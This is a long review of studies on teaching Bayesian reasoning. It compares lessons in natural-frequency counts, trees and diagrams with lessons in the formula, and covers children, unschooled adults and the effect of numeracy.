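In a lesson that uses counts, students learn to imagine a round number of people, such as 1,000, and divide them into groups, usually by drawing a tree. Suppose, for example, that 100 of the 1,000 people are drunk and 900 are sober. The test is positive for 93 of the drunk people and 450 of the sober ones. That makes 543 positive results, of which 93, or 17%, belong to drunk people.

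The lesson in counts saves little arithmetic, because a student who starts from percentages still has to multiply to fill in the tree. The main difference is that a student who forgets the tree can rebuild it by asking what would happen to 1,000 people, while a student who forgets the denominator of the formula has no easy way to work it out. If this matters, the effects of lessons in counts should last longer than those of lessons in the formula.

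### How long each lesson lasts

In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to compare teaching people Bayes' formula with teaching them to draw grids or trees of counts. As Fenwick and colleagues report, hardly anyone could solve the problems beforehand. After the tutorial, the formula group solved about 60% of them and the counts group solved 75% to 90%. Both lessons also helped with new problems. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to around 20%, while the counts group was still doing well.

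People who had learned the formula remembered it much better when Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered rewards, and still solved about 70% of the problems. In interviews, some said they had gone over the method in the meantime to earn the bonus, so the 70% doesn't measure unaided memory. The result suggests that people can retain the formula if they review it, but that most forget it otherwise.

In 2002, Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage reported the results of a one-hour class that taught medical students to use either counts or the formula. At the start, 0.9% of the counts group and 3% of the formula group could solve the problems. Two months later, 47% of the counts group and 16% of the formula group could. Some of this improvement may have come from having taken the test before. In Steib and colleagues' trial, students who took no course improved by about 10 percentage points over a similar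 period. A gain of that size would account for most of the formula group's 13-point improvement, but less than a quarter of the counts group's 46-point improvement.

Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, divided 113 students among four methods: Bayes' theorem, two-by-two tables, grids of counts and trees of counts. The lesson included written instructions, a demonstration and time for questions. Right after the lesson, all four groups did equally well on new problems. Four weeks later, the group taught Bayes' theorem solved fewer problems than the others. The groups averaged fewer than 30 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference among the three diagrams. But the decline in the Bayes' theorem group matches what the other two studies found.

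### Lessons that work without counts

Students taught with counts also learn how the groups in a problem relate to each other, so the benefit may not come from the counts themselves. In 2015, Miroslav Sirota, Lenka Kostovičová and Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau tried to separate these two effects. They taught some students with counts of people and others with one person's chances, using diagrams in both lessons, and compared them with students who had no such training. According to Fenwick and colleagues, trained students got 64% to 74% of answers right immediately after training and about 55% a week later.

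The two lessons worked about equally well. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no difference, which is moderate evidence. This means the data were five times as likely if the lessons were equally effective as if they were not. Someone who had thought both possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no difference at 83%.

Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau concluded that students had learned the structure of the problems rather than a new number format. But "3 chances out of 15" involves the same arithmetic as "3 people out of 15", as the dispute over Girotto and Gonzalez's experiments showed, so the students may have received nearly the same lesson in different words. A week is also too short to reveal the kind of forgetting that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found after five weeks.

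Jeffrey Starns and colleagues moved further away from counts by teaching people to compare the lengths of bars. In the breathalyser problem, a student could draw a 10-centimetre bar for drunk people and a 90-centimetre bar for sober people. Shading 93% of the short bar and half of the long one gives lengths of 9.3 and 45 centimetres, in the same proportion as the 93 and 450 people in the tree. One of the students in Salzburg had invented a similar method by cutting up a beam.

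The training brought people's answers much closer to the correct odds, even when they no longer had bars to look at. In some cases it worked as well as teaching Bayes' theorem directly. Closeness to the correct odds is an easier standard to improve on than the share of correct answers, because an answer can move closer and still be wrong. Starns and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well with extreme probabilities. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the bar for healthy people is a metre long, the bar for sick people is a tenth of a millimetre.

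### Two videos in South Korea

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, found no overall advantage to teaching with counts rather than the formula. They randomly assigned students at two South Korean medical schools to watch a 15-minute video about either the formula or a tree of counts. The 231 students in the analysis answered questions stated in percentages before the video, right after it and a month later.

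| Correct answers | Tree of counts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 69% | 69% |
| Straight after | 87% | 86% |
| One month later | 72% | 68% |

Both videos seemed to work well at first, but a month later neither group was significantly better than at the start. The study had no untrained group, so some of the early gain may have come from practice.

A starting score of 69% is unusually high for problems in percentages. One reason is that students chose among four answers, so guessing would have given 25%. The wrong options were the base rate, the hit rate, and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In a question about a mammogram with a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, the wrong options were therefore 1%, 90% and 81%, and the right answer was about 9%. A student who realised only that the answer must lie between the base rate and the hit rate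 would have had two options left. However, Kim and colleagues found no pure guesswork in the students' handwritten calculations, and they point out that South Korean medical schools are extremely competitive.

The formula video used a two-by-two table of counts to explain where each part of the formula comes from, as South Korean medical schools often do. Both groups therefore saw counts, which may be why the formula group did so well.

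About 60% of the students had already taken a class on the accuracy of medical tests. Before the videos, they averaged 69%, the same as the other students. The comparison is weaker evidence about people who have never studied probability, because students at such selective schools have probably studied it in mathematics.

Previous classes did seem to affect what students remembered from the videos. Among students who had not taken a class, those who saw the tree solved 75% of the problems a month later, compared with 59% for those who saw the formula. The tree group also did better on two non-medical questions, about defective materials and incorrect tax returns (83% against 66%). Among students who had taken a class, the formula group did slightly better on the medical problems (74% against 71%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

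Kim and colleagues suggest that students who know the formula tend to stick with it, like the people in Luchins's water-jar study who kept using his complicated method. Among students who watched the tree video, 28% of those who had taken a previous class drew such trees, compared with 50% of the rest. The researchers therefore recommend teaching counts early in medical school, before students learn the formula.

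The recommendation is based on only 94 students without a previous class, and the reported percentages imply that just 35 from the tree group and 31 from the formula group took the later test. Across the whole trial, 80% of the tree group and 72% of the formula group completed this test. They took it remotely and without supervision, so some of the decline over the month may reflect less effort rather than forgetting.

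### Four courses and a group without one

Steib and colleagues ran the most informative of these trials. They randomly assigned 255 law students and 260 medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course, and tested everyone before the course, after it on the same day, and about eight weeks later. Students received about $75 only if they took all three tests. All 515 did, so dropout cannot explain the results.

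The courses lasted 32 minutes on average, including a 10-minute exercise with feedback. Each taught a different way to get from the given percentages to the answer:

- The school course used the probability tree found in German textbooks. The researchers had experienced teachers help design it, so that it would have a fair chance.
- The counts course taught students to convert percentages into counts, without a diagram.
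- The double-tree course added the double tree described earlier, which students filled in with counts.
- The unit-square course used a square whose areas stand for shares of the population. In the breathalyser problem, a vertical line separates a strip for drunk people, 10% of the width, from the rest. Positive results fill 93% of the strip's height and 50% of the height of the rest. Students also write the counts in each area.

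The researchers did not teach icon arrays, because a student would need to draw 10,000 icons for some realistic problems.

All the test questions gave percentages and no diagram, and an answer had to be within half a percentage point of the exact value to count as correct. The table shows the results that the researchers' statistical model estimates for a student with average grades in mathematics. Such a student would have solved about 15% of the problems at the start.

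| Course | Same day | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 72% | 57% |
| School tree with probabilities | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

All four courses helped, and the double tree was clearly better than the rest on both occasions. The differences among the other three could be due to chance. Students who took no course also improved by about 10 points, perhaps because some questions appeared in all three tests. That is about half the counts course's gain eight weeks later. Without an untrained group for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the course.

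The school course did as well as the counts course, even after eight weeks. This conflicts with the earlier studies, in which people who had learned to work with probabilities forgot much more. Steib and colleagues suggest that the school course benefited from its diagram or its careful design. They would like to see a test after about a year, because they suspect that the two courses' results might differ by then.

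Their reason is in the notes that students made during the tests. The table shows how many students drew the diagram they had learned.

| Diagram | Same day | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| School tree | 86% | 78% |
| Double tree with counts | 79% | 50% |
| Unit square | 58% | 22% |

After eight weeks, most students in the school course could still draw the tree, but they had forgotten how to use it and solved far fewer problems than before. The double tree is harder to remember, but unlike the school tree, it shows the answer once it is complete.

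The unit square did worse than the researchers had expected. In an earlier study with a lesson on paper, the success rate had risen from about 10% to 80–90%. Many problems in the new trial had very low base rates, which are hard to draw to scale. One problem, about software that recognises banned football fans, had a base rate of 0.5%, so a student drawing a 10-centimetre square would need a strip half a millimetre wide.

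Diagrams also seemed to reduce the inverse fallacy. On the same day, students in the three courses with diagrams gave the hit rate as their answer much less often than before. In the counts course, this error fell only about as much as among students who took no course. Students who convert percentages into counts in their heads can apparently still lose track of which group the question is about.

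### Who learns most

Students with better final grades in school mathematics solved more problems at the start and generally learned more. Steib and colleagues compare this to the "Matthew effect", the tendency for people who already have an advantage to gain more. On the German scale from 0 to 15, the medical students averaged 12.7 and the law students 9.7, and this difference probably explains much of the medical students' large lead.

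When tested on the same day, a student one standard deviation above average in mathematics gained about 6 points more than an average student from the counts course, and about 10 points more from the unit square. With the double tree, the gain did not depend on mathematics grade, and the researchers describe this course as equally suited to all levels of achievement. Eight weeks later, however, the stronger student's estimated extra gain was about 9 points with the double tree too. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that weaker students may have forgotten more of what they learned.

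These results do not show that more mathematics at school would make people better at Bayesian problems. A final grade reflects effort and interest as well as knowledge, and all three could help a student learn from a short course. Nearly all of these students had presumably studied some probability at school, yet without a course they solved at most about a quarter of the problems.

The trial also gave law students a medical problem and medical students a legal one. Both groups did about as well on these as on problems from their own field. None of the courses explained how to work out a probability after a negative result, but students solved those questions at a similar rate. This suggests that they understood the method and were not just repeating one calculation.

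### Counts in the lesson and in the question

If a course teaches people to produce counts from percentages, it might no longer matter which of the two a problem gives them. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, tested this with 577 medical students, who took a one-hour class on converting percentages into trees of counts. They spent half the hour practicing in groups of four, and answered the same two questions before and after the class.

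One question used counts. In a town of 1,000 people, 500 are in a choir, including 100 men. The other 500 include 300 men. The student had to work out how likely a man is to be in the choir, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

The other question used percentages. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red, and 20% of the red ones are poisonous. Of the mushrooms that are not red, 5% are poisonous. The student had to work out how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red. Out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the other 80 are poisonous, so the answer is 50%.

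| Correct answers | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Choir, in counts | 68% | 89% |
| Mushrooms, in percentages | 36% | 64% |

The class and the use of counts instead of percentages each helped, and students did best with both. After an hour of training in converting percentages, they did about as well on the mushroom question as they had on the choir question without training. More than a third still got the mushroom question wrong. The class also improved answers to the choir question, which needed no conversion, so students must also have learned something about which groups to compare.

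The two questions are not equally difficult, which makes the comparison between formats less certain. The mushrooms come in three colours, which adds a distraction. But the correct answer is 50%, which people often give when they are unsure, and this may have raised the scores.

The study is also weak evidence about the class. There was no untrained group, and students answered the same questions again right after the class and were not tested later. Of the 822 students in the three year groups, 203 did not attend or declined to take part, and another 42 took only one of the tests. In the study's favour, the class took place as a normal part of medical training, and 173 students improved on the mushroom question while only 8 got worse.

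Alaina Talboy and Sandra Schneider tested a tutorial lasting less than ten minutes and included an untrained group. All their problems presented the numbers as counts. Fenwick and colleagues report that about 70% of the trained people solved at least one problem, compared with just under 55% of the untrained. Solving one problem is an easy standard to meet, but a gain of about 15 percentage points is respectable for such a short lesson. It supports the finding that instruction can help people even when they already have counts.

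### Harder problems and second tests

A real diagnosis may involve several possible diseases, or a test that can come back unclear. In 2015, Hoffrage, Stefan Krauss, Laura Martignon and Gigerenzer taught people to solve simple problems and then gave them more complicated ones, including some with two tests. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people who had learned to use counts answered 73% to 81% of the complicated problems correctly. Those who had learned the formula, or how to translate percentages into counts, answered 18% to 40% correctly. People faced with percentages would have to translate them, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to what such a lesson can achieve in practice.

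Trees also become unmanageable as the number of tests grows. Each yes-or-no test doubles the number of groups at the bottom, so a tree ends in 2,048 groups after ten tests and more than two million after twenty. With odds, each new result requires only one more multiplication.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared counts with odds for one test and for two tests in a row. The study included no lesson, but its results are relevant to which method a course should teach. The 329 participants, 167 medical students and 162 psychology students, worked with both formats in random order. The text described an unnamed virus but used the numbers from the mammography problem.

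When the problem is given in counts, 8 of the 103 people with one positive result are infected. To work out the chance of infection after a second positive result, a student has to turn the counts back into rates. The test will be positive again for 80% of the 8 infected people, or about 6, and for 9.6% of the 95 others, or about 9. So about 6 of the 15 people with two positive results are infected.

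In odds, the student starts with 10 to 990 and learns that a positive result makes the odds eight times as high. One positive result gives 80 to 990, and a second gives 640 to 990. This is a probability of 39%, close to the 6 out of 15 found with counts. (The small difference comes from rounding.)

| Correct answers | Counts | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 36% | 22% |
| Two positive results | 5% | 11% |

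Students did better with counts when the problem had one test and better with odds when it had two, but nearly everyone failed the problem with two tests. Of the 119 students who got the first answer right with counts, only 12 also got the second. With odds, 29 of 71 did. A typical mistake with odds was to answer "80 to 920" instead of "80 to 990", presumably to keep the total at 1,000. Students also found the odds harder to understand.

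Students who had seen similar problems before were especially good with counts, but odds gave them no advantage when there were two tests. Schulz and colleagues think that relying on one familiar method may make people less flexible. The same explanation applies to the opposite pattern in South Korea, where the familiar method was the formula. Schulz and colleagues recommend teaching odds alongside counts. That seems sensible, but someone would first have to test whether a lesson in odds raises the 11% by much.

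Both calculations assume that errors on the two tests are independent. A harmless cyst that caused a false alarm on one mammogram will probably cause another on the next, so multiplying by eight again makes cancer seem too likely, an error that a student who has learned only to multiply would not notice.

### From word problems to real forecasts

Every problem in these courses supplies the base rate and has a known answer, whereas people who predict real events have to find a base rate themselves. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, tested a brief course under these real-world conditions, in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree estimated the chances of political and economic events around the world, often revising their estimates as news came in.

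The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in probability and others to no training. The training advised forecasters to look for a comparison class (a set of similar past cases) and to start with how often the event had happened in those cases. For example, to predict whether a president will lose office this year, a forecaster could first look up how often presidents lose office. The training also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases.

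The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In its simplest form, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared), so lower scores are better. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters across the four years of the tournament. A 10% improvement would lower an average score from 0.20 to 0.18.

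This gain is not comparable with the larger-looking rise from 15% to 72% on word problems, and no method can remove all the uncertainty from a forecast. The study's design is strong in that it had a randomly chosen untrained group and the forecasts continued for months after the training. However, volunteers could lose interest and stop forecasting, which would distort the comparison if the training affected who stayed.

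The tournament cannot show how much of the improvement came from using base rates, because the training gave several kinds of advice at once. The hour of instruction still helped people who already had degrees.

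## From 2006: children, unschooled adults and the general public

Most people in the training studies had reached university, and many had studied probability at school. To see what people can do without being taught probability, researchers have to test children who have not yet studied it or adults who never went to school. The first study to give children numerical Bayesian problems appears to date from 2006.

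### Red noses in Beijing

In *Children Can Solve Bayesian Problems*, Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006) tested pupils aged 9 to 12 at ordinary primary schools in Beijing. In one problem, 10 of every 100 people in a village lie. Of the 10 liars, 8 have a red nose, as do 9 of the other 90 people. The children had to say how many of the people with red noses lie, and only the exact answer, 8 out of 17, counted as correct. Other children received the same problem in percentages. For comparison, the researchers also tested two groups of adults, mostly in their twenties and studying for a business degree.

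| Problems solved | Percentages | Counts, first study | Counts, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | 0% | 17% | 19% |
| Fifth grade | 0% | 30% | 42% |
| Sixth grade | 0% | 70% | 48% |
| Adults | About half | 75% | 77% |

With counts, sixth graders did about as well as the adults did with percentages. The children's scores of zero with percentages don't show whether they could reason about the groups, because they could not read the notation. Chinese primary schools did not teach percentages until the middle of sixth grade, and Zhu and Gigerenzer tested the sixth graders before then. Some children gave impossible answers such as 160%.

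The averages combine children who solved most of the problems with children who solved none. In the second study, 16 of the 30 sixth graders solved at least seven of the ten problems, while 11 solved none. One fourth grader solved all ten. A frequent wrong answer was "10 out of 17", which has the right total but counts all ten liars, including the two without red noses. The inverse fallacy, here the answer "8 out of 10", was no more common than expected from random guessing.

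### Italy and Germany

Pighin, Girotto and Tentori (2017), in *Children's quantitative Bayesian inferences from natural frequencies and number of chances*, gave Italian children five of the Beijing problems, and very few answered correctly. Three quarters of the fourth to sixth graders solved none. The Italian adults solved only 27% of the problems.

Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, had more success with 168 children in the German city of Osnabrück, none of whom had studied probability at school. They gave the children eight of the Beijing problems, slightly adapted and all stated in counts. Fifth graders solved 35%, sixth graders 44% and seventh graders 63%. Some younger children ran out of time. Counting only the problems they reached, fifth graders solved 38% and sixth graders 45%, compared with 39% and 53% in Beijing.

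Nobody has explained why the Italian children did so badly. Better mathematics teaching in China can't be the reason, because the German fifth graders did as well as the Chinese ones. The Italian test was probably closer to ordinary conditions, since the Italian adults' 27% is close to the 24% that McDowell and Jacobs estimated for a plain study with counts, whereas the adults in Beijing solved about three quarters. But this doesn't explain why even the youngest group of German children did better than the Italian adults. Girotto and Gigerenzer had been on opposite sides of the dispute over chances and counts, so a replication by a team with no stake in it would be valuable.

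The Osnabrück study also tested how well the children understood one of the problems, about a packet in which 20 of every 100 cookies are salty. Of the salty cookies, 14 are round, as are 24 of the other 80. Before answering, the children judged six statements, such as "All round cookies are salty" and "Most of the salty cookies are round". In each grade, children who judged all six correctly solved 20 to 30 percentage points more of the problems than the other children did. Children with better marks in mathematics also did better. Splitting the question into two parts, which had greatly helped students in Provence, made no difference.

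### Counting wizards' hats

Younger children may struggle with written numbers, so Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried icon arrays. One problem was about 20 students at a school for wizards. Five have a magic wand, and 4 of those 5 also have a magic hat. Of the 15 without a wand, 12 have a hat. A child who sees a picture of all 20 can count the 16 students with hats, then the 4 of those who also have a wand, and write "4 out of 16". The child doesn't have to add or read any numbers in the text.

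In two studies in Berlin, 242 second and fourth graders, aged about 7 and 9, each worked on six problems of this kind. All the children read the problems in counts, and a randomly chosen half also saw the pictures. The second-grade figures below are calculated from the number of children with each score.

| Exact answers | Counts in the text | Counts with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Second grade | 10% | 25% |
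| Fourth grade | 34% | 59% |

With pictures, 59% of the fourth graders also solved more than half of their problems. Luck cannot explain these results. If the second graders had combined numbers from the text at random, they would have gotten 7 or 8 of 750 answers right, but they got 130 right.

The children had some help, however, because the experimenter first read out a similar problem, its answer and a short explanation. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that second graders would not otherwise have understood the task, and that the explanation taught no general principle. This is reasonable, and the example can't explain the advantage of the pictures, since every child heard it. But a worked example still gives some instruction, so it would be unfair to compare these children's 59% with the 24% of adults who solve a single problem without one.

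Second graders in Berlin also committed the inverse fallacy, answering "4 out of 5", or its equivalent in the other problems, 16% of the time with pictures and 22% without. Poor teaching may encourage the fallacy, but these children had never seen Bayes' rule or a probability tree, so people can commit it without any such teaching.

### Children with dyscalculia

Dyscalculia is a learning disorder that makes arithmetic unusually hard. Teachers and therapists expected children with dyscalculia to solve none of the problems. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested 37 of these children, aged just under 10 on average. For 20 of them, the researchers removed every number from the text, writing that "some" students have a wand, and showed the pictures. These children solved 50% of the problems, and 19 of the 20 solved at least one. The other 17 read a simplified version that gave the numbers as counts,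 and they solved 20%.

The 50% is close to the 59% for fourth graders without dyscalculia, but the two groups did slightly different tasks. Before giving a number, the children with dyscalculia had to circle every student with a hat in green, then cross out in red those who also had a wand. They got this right 77% of the time. A child who had marked the students correctly only needed to count the two marked groups to get the answer, so the colouring may have guided some children to the solution.

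The diagnosis was also uncertain, because a second test, which measured how well the children could estimate quantities, confirmed it for only about half of them. The children with a confirmed diagnosis did as well as the others, so mistaken diagnoses probably do not explain the result. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that children who find written numbers very difficult can still pick out and compare the right groups.

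### Young children revising a bet

Children under 7 cannot be expected to write an answer such as "4 out of 16", but they can bet on an outcome. In 2008, Girotto and Gonzalez reported experiments in which children chose between two outcomes. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) describes a typical task. A box holds eight chips: four red and round, one red and square, and three green and square. The experimenter asks which colour she will draw, and the better bet is red. She then draws a chip without looking, feels it and says that it is square. Three of the four square chips are green, so the child should switch to green.

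Five-year-olds do switch their bets, and they also revised them well when the outcome depended on a single act by a person instead of a random draw. Yet children of this age can fail when the task changes slightly. When an experimenter repeatedly draws chips from the same box and asks the child to predict each one, many name whichever colour they did not name last time.

Younger children do worse. Girotto and Fontanari (2016), in *Young children do not succeed in choice tasks that imply evaluating chances*, tested children aged 3 to 5 on choices that babies seem to manage. All the age groups chose well when no chance was involved, but only the 5-year-olds chose well when they had to weigh probabilities. The 3- and 4-year-olds guessed or followed superficial rules. The evidence about babies comes partly from how long they look at likely and unlikely events. A baby who looks longer at an unlikely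 event may have expected the likely one but be unable to use that expectation to make a choice.

Older children can also fail when the relevant facts are presented separately. *From perception to inference* describes a computer game in which a child looks for treasure in one of several houses. Animals give tips about which house holds the treasure and which holds a spider, and a symbol at the edge of the screen shows how often each animal is right. Children aged 5 and 6 did not consistently follow the most reliable animal, and two thirds of 9- and 10-year-olds also neglected the probabilities. The game, like a word problem, requires the child to combine a tip with a separate figure for its accuracy, whereas in the box of chips the child can see all the relevant facts by looking at the square ones.

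### Maya adults in Guatemala

Children who have not studied probability differ from adults in many other ways, including memory and attention. Laura Fontanari, Girotto and colleagues therefore tested adults in remote parts of Guatemala who had never been to school. In *Probabilistic cognition in two indigenous Mayan groups* (2014), they compare these adults, speakers of Kaqchikel and K'iche' who could neither read nor use written numbers, with Maya schoolchildren aged 7 to 9 and Italian adults.

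In the simplest task, people predicted the colour of a chip from a basket with three blue chips and one green one. Another task was the two-stage bet already described. According to Physics Today's *Probabilistic reasoning is not dependent on education* (2014), one set held four red squares, one red circle and three green circles. People first bet on red, then switched to green when told that the chip was a circle.

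Two further tasks did not involve updating a belief. In one, people chose which of two sets was more likely to yield a winning chip. Sometimes the set with more winners also had so many losers that it was the worse choice, so counting only the winners would have given the wrong answer. However, the proportions of winners were far apart, at 25% and 75%. In the other task, people predicted whether two chips drawn at random would be the same colour or different colours (Medical Xpress, *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows*, 2014). This is harder than it sounds. With two red and two green chips, for example, four of the six possible pairs are mixed.

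The unschooled adults performed well on all of these tasks, and Fontanari and colleagues could not distinguish their results from those of the schoolchildren or the Italians. *We don't need no education to weigh up chance* (2014), a news story about the research, reports that there were 20 Maya adults and that the Maya did "almost as well" as the Italians. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so its results don't prove that the groups were equally good.

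Another study suggests that unschooled people share some of schooled people's errors as well as their successes. When two ratios are equal, students tend to prefer the one with larger numbers, such as 30 winners among 40 chips over 3 among 4. In *Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population*, Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2019) found the same preference among people who live by farming and foraging in the Bolivian rainforest.

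### How much a correct bet proves

In the chip tasks, people see the whole population and only have to choose between two outcomes. They do not read percentages or say how likely an outcome is. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. Girotto warned against generalising too far from the Maya results, since his team had not tested more advanced reasoning.

The two-stage bet also cannot reveal base-rate neglect. In the box with five red and three green chips, all three green chips and one of the five red chips are square, so the chance that a square chip is green is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A person who ignored how many chips there were of each colour would arrive at 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%, and a person who committed the inverse fallacy would say 100%. Both would bet on green, as would someone who reasoned correctly. The task does identify people who ignore the new evidence and stick with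 red.

A different box would distinguish between them. Suppose it held ten red chips, four of them square, and three green chips, all square. A square chip would then more likely be red, by 4 to 3, but someone who ignored the base rate would bet on green. With the chips in view, many people would probably still get this right by counting the square chips of each color, because those counts already combine the base rate with the evidence, as natural frequencies do.

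In the Berlin experiments, the same children chose which of two groups was larger and gave exact figures, and they found choosing much easier. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked whether more of the students with hats had a wand or had none. In the first study, second graders answered 78% of these questions correctly but gave the exact figure less than a quarter of the time, even with pictures. Fourth graders chose correctly about 90% of the time. Asking about one student instead of a group made the choice harder for second graders, who then got about 66% right, but not for fourth graders.

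Girotto and Pighin conclude that people have a correct basic sense of prior and posterior probability whatever their culture or education. The evidence supports this for small sets of visible objects. It also rules out the claim that nobody can revise a probability sensibly without lessons, which is one version of the common explanation for people's errors. But solving the mammography problem takes much more than placing a bet, and people learn most of the extra skills at school: reading percentages, multiplying them and stating a proportion.

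### Numeracy and age

Many adults have a weak grasp of these skills. In a representative sample of Americans that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, 30% could not convert 1% to 10 in 1,000, and three quarters could not express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Every course that teaches people to turn percentages into counts starts with the first conversion. In the latest OECD Survey of Adult Skills (2022–2023), about a quarter of adults aged 16 to 65 scored at or below the lowest level of numeracy. People at that level can do simple sums with whole numbers or money but may struggle with problems that take several steps.

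If counts are easier because they need less arithmetic, they might be most useful to people with poor numeracy. In 2009, Mirta Galesic, Gigerenzer and Nils Straubinger reported that counts helped older adults and people with low numeracy interpret screening tests. The gap between less and more numerate people was much smaller with counts than with probabilities.

Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. In their study of 342 college students, counts improved performance mainly among those with high numeracy. They suggested that people need a certain level of numerical skill before counts help them. In 2012, Trent Hill and Gary Brase found less support for such a threshold. More numerate people did better overall, but there was little consistent evidence that only they benefited from counts.

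Part of the disagreement depends on how researchers measure the benefit. In McDowell and Jacobs's figures, using counts raised the success rate from 4% to 26% among the less numerate and from 15% to 51% among the more numerate. The gain in percentage points is larger for the more numerate (36 against 22), but the odds of success rose more for the less numerate (about eightfold against sixfold).

On a hard problem, counts can seem to help only people above some threshold of numeracy, even if they multiply everyone's odds of success by the same factor. Suppose that factor is seven. A group that solves 1% of problems stated in percentages would then solve about 7% of those stated in counts, while a group that starts at 15% would solve 55%. In a study of ordinary size, the first improvement could easily be too small to detect. Less numerate people do seem to benefit from counts, but most of them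 still fail on difficult problems.

### Who the "laypeople" are

Girotto and Pighin point out that the evidence for clearer formats comes mostly from educated people, such as undergraduates and physicians, and that even among them only about half succeed. They contrast this with two studies of pregnant women, many of whom had no more than a high school education. Almost all the women failed to work out what a positive prenatal test meant, even when the researchers presented the numbers as counts. The women had good reason to care about the answer, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation.

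Girotto and Pighin go too far in inferring from these studies that clearer formats do not help the general public at all. Siegrist and Keller's random samples of the general population included many people with little education, and counts helped them. The wording of the problems may explain some of the difference in results, since Sirota and colleagues later found that almost nobody could solve standard medical problems stated as counts until the researchers rewrote the text.

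Random samples like Siegrist and Keller's are unusual. The typical "layperson" in this literature is a student, often of psychology, or someone who answers online surveys for a small fee. Online samples are more varied in age and occupation than student samples, but they can still be highly educated. Most participants in Sirota and colleagues' first experiment, for example, had a degree. As Jacobs notes, some studies tested laypeople and others chose people with above-average statistical literacy, yet their success rates often appear side by side.

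This makes it risky to compare children with adults across studies. The seventh graders in Osnabrück solved 63% of their problems, far more than the degree holders in Sirota and colleagues' experiments. But the children worked in class under supervision, on problems written for their age, and received chocolate. The adults worked unsupervised for a few minutes on a medical text that was hard to follow. A fair comparison would give both groups the same problems under the same conditions, as in Beijing, where adults did better than every grade of children, and in Italy, where nearly everyone did badly.

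## From 2017: learning from experience and repeated practice

The children and Maya adults who bet on coloured chips could see the chips, but most adults in this research read a few sentences of numbers, answer once and never find out whether they were right. Recent experiments have tested whether people do better when they see cases one at a time, and whether they improve with practice without being taught a method.

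### Reading the rates or seeing the cases

A woman could learn about mammograms from a leaflet that gives the figures 1%, 80% and 9.6%. Someone working at a screening clinic could learn the same facts by seeing, one woman after another, who tested positive and who turned out to have cancer. Schulze and Hertwig (2021) review this contrast in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, calling learning from the leaflet "description" and learning at the clinic "experience". Natural frequencies such as "8 of the 103 women" fall somewhere in between, because they come from counting cases but someone else has done the counting.

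Schulze and Hertwig define experience broadly. It can mean observing a series of cases, making the same kind of judgment many times, or learning the outcome after each judgment. These may have quite different effects, so an experiment that combines them can't show which one helped.

Learning from experience also works less well when events are rare. In studies of gambling, people who read the odds tend to act as though rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who learn the odds by drawing samples tend to act as though rare outcomes were less likely than they are. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare outcomes. If 1% of women have cancer, someone who sees 50 women has about a 60% chance of seeing none with the disease.

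### A slideshow and a pack of cards

*Experienced Probabilities Increase Understanding of Diagnostic Test Results* (Armstrong and Spaniol, 2017) compared two ways of learning about screening tests for two fictitious diseases. The participants were 80 adults aged 17 to 34 and 80 aged 65 to 87. Some read a passage containing the statistics. Others watched a slideshow of individual patients, in which sick people and positive results appeared as often as the statistics implied.

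Both age groups answered more accurately after the slideshow. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, errors were about five times as large among people who had read the passage. Readers overestimated the chance that someone with a positive result was ill and underestimated the chance that someone with a negative result was healthy. Even so, people who had seen the slideshow were no more inclined than readers to rely on their own judgment, and both groups said they would rather leave medical decisions to a doctor.

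People who watch a slideshow of patients from one population also get natural frequencies, because they can count the positive results and how many of those belong to sick patients. The benefit might therefore come from the counts rather than from seeing the cases in sequence. The same doubt applies to a larger experiment in Berlin, and enough details of that experiment were published to judge how serious the doubt is.

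In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) tested 100 children aged 8 to 11 and 100 adults aged 19 to 35, and paid them €1 for each correct answer. In one problem, 40% of the people in a town have hurt their hands in the cold. Of those with hurt hands, 90% wear gloves, as do 40% of the others. The question is how likely a person wearing gloves is to have hurt hands, and the answer is 60%.

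Half the participants read the problem in percentages. For the other half, an experimenter shuffled 25 cards, each showing one person from the town, and laid them on the table one by one in four groups. The experimenter then gave the counts: 10 of the 25 people had hurt their hands, 9 of those 10 wore gloves, and so did 6 of the other 15. The cards stayed on the table, and participants could rearrange them before answering "9 out of 15". A second problem, about playing cards with pictures of cats, worked the same way.

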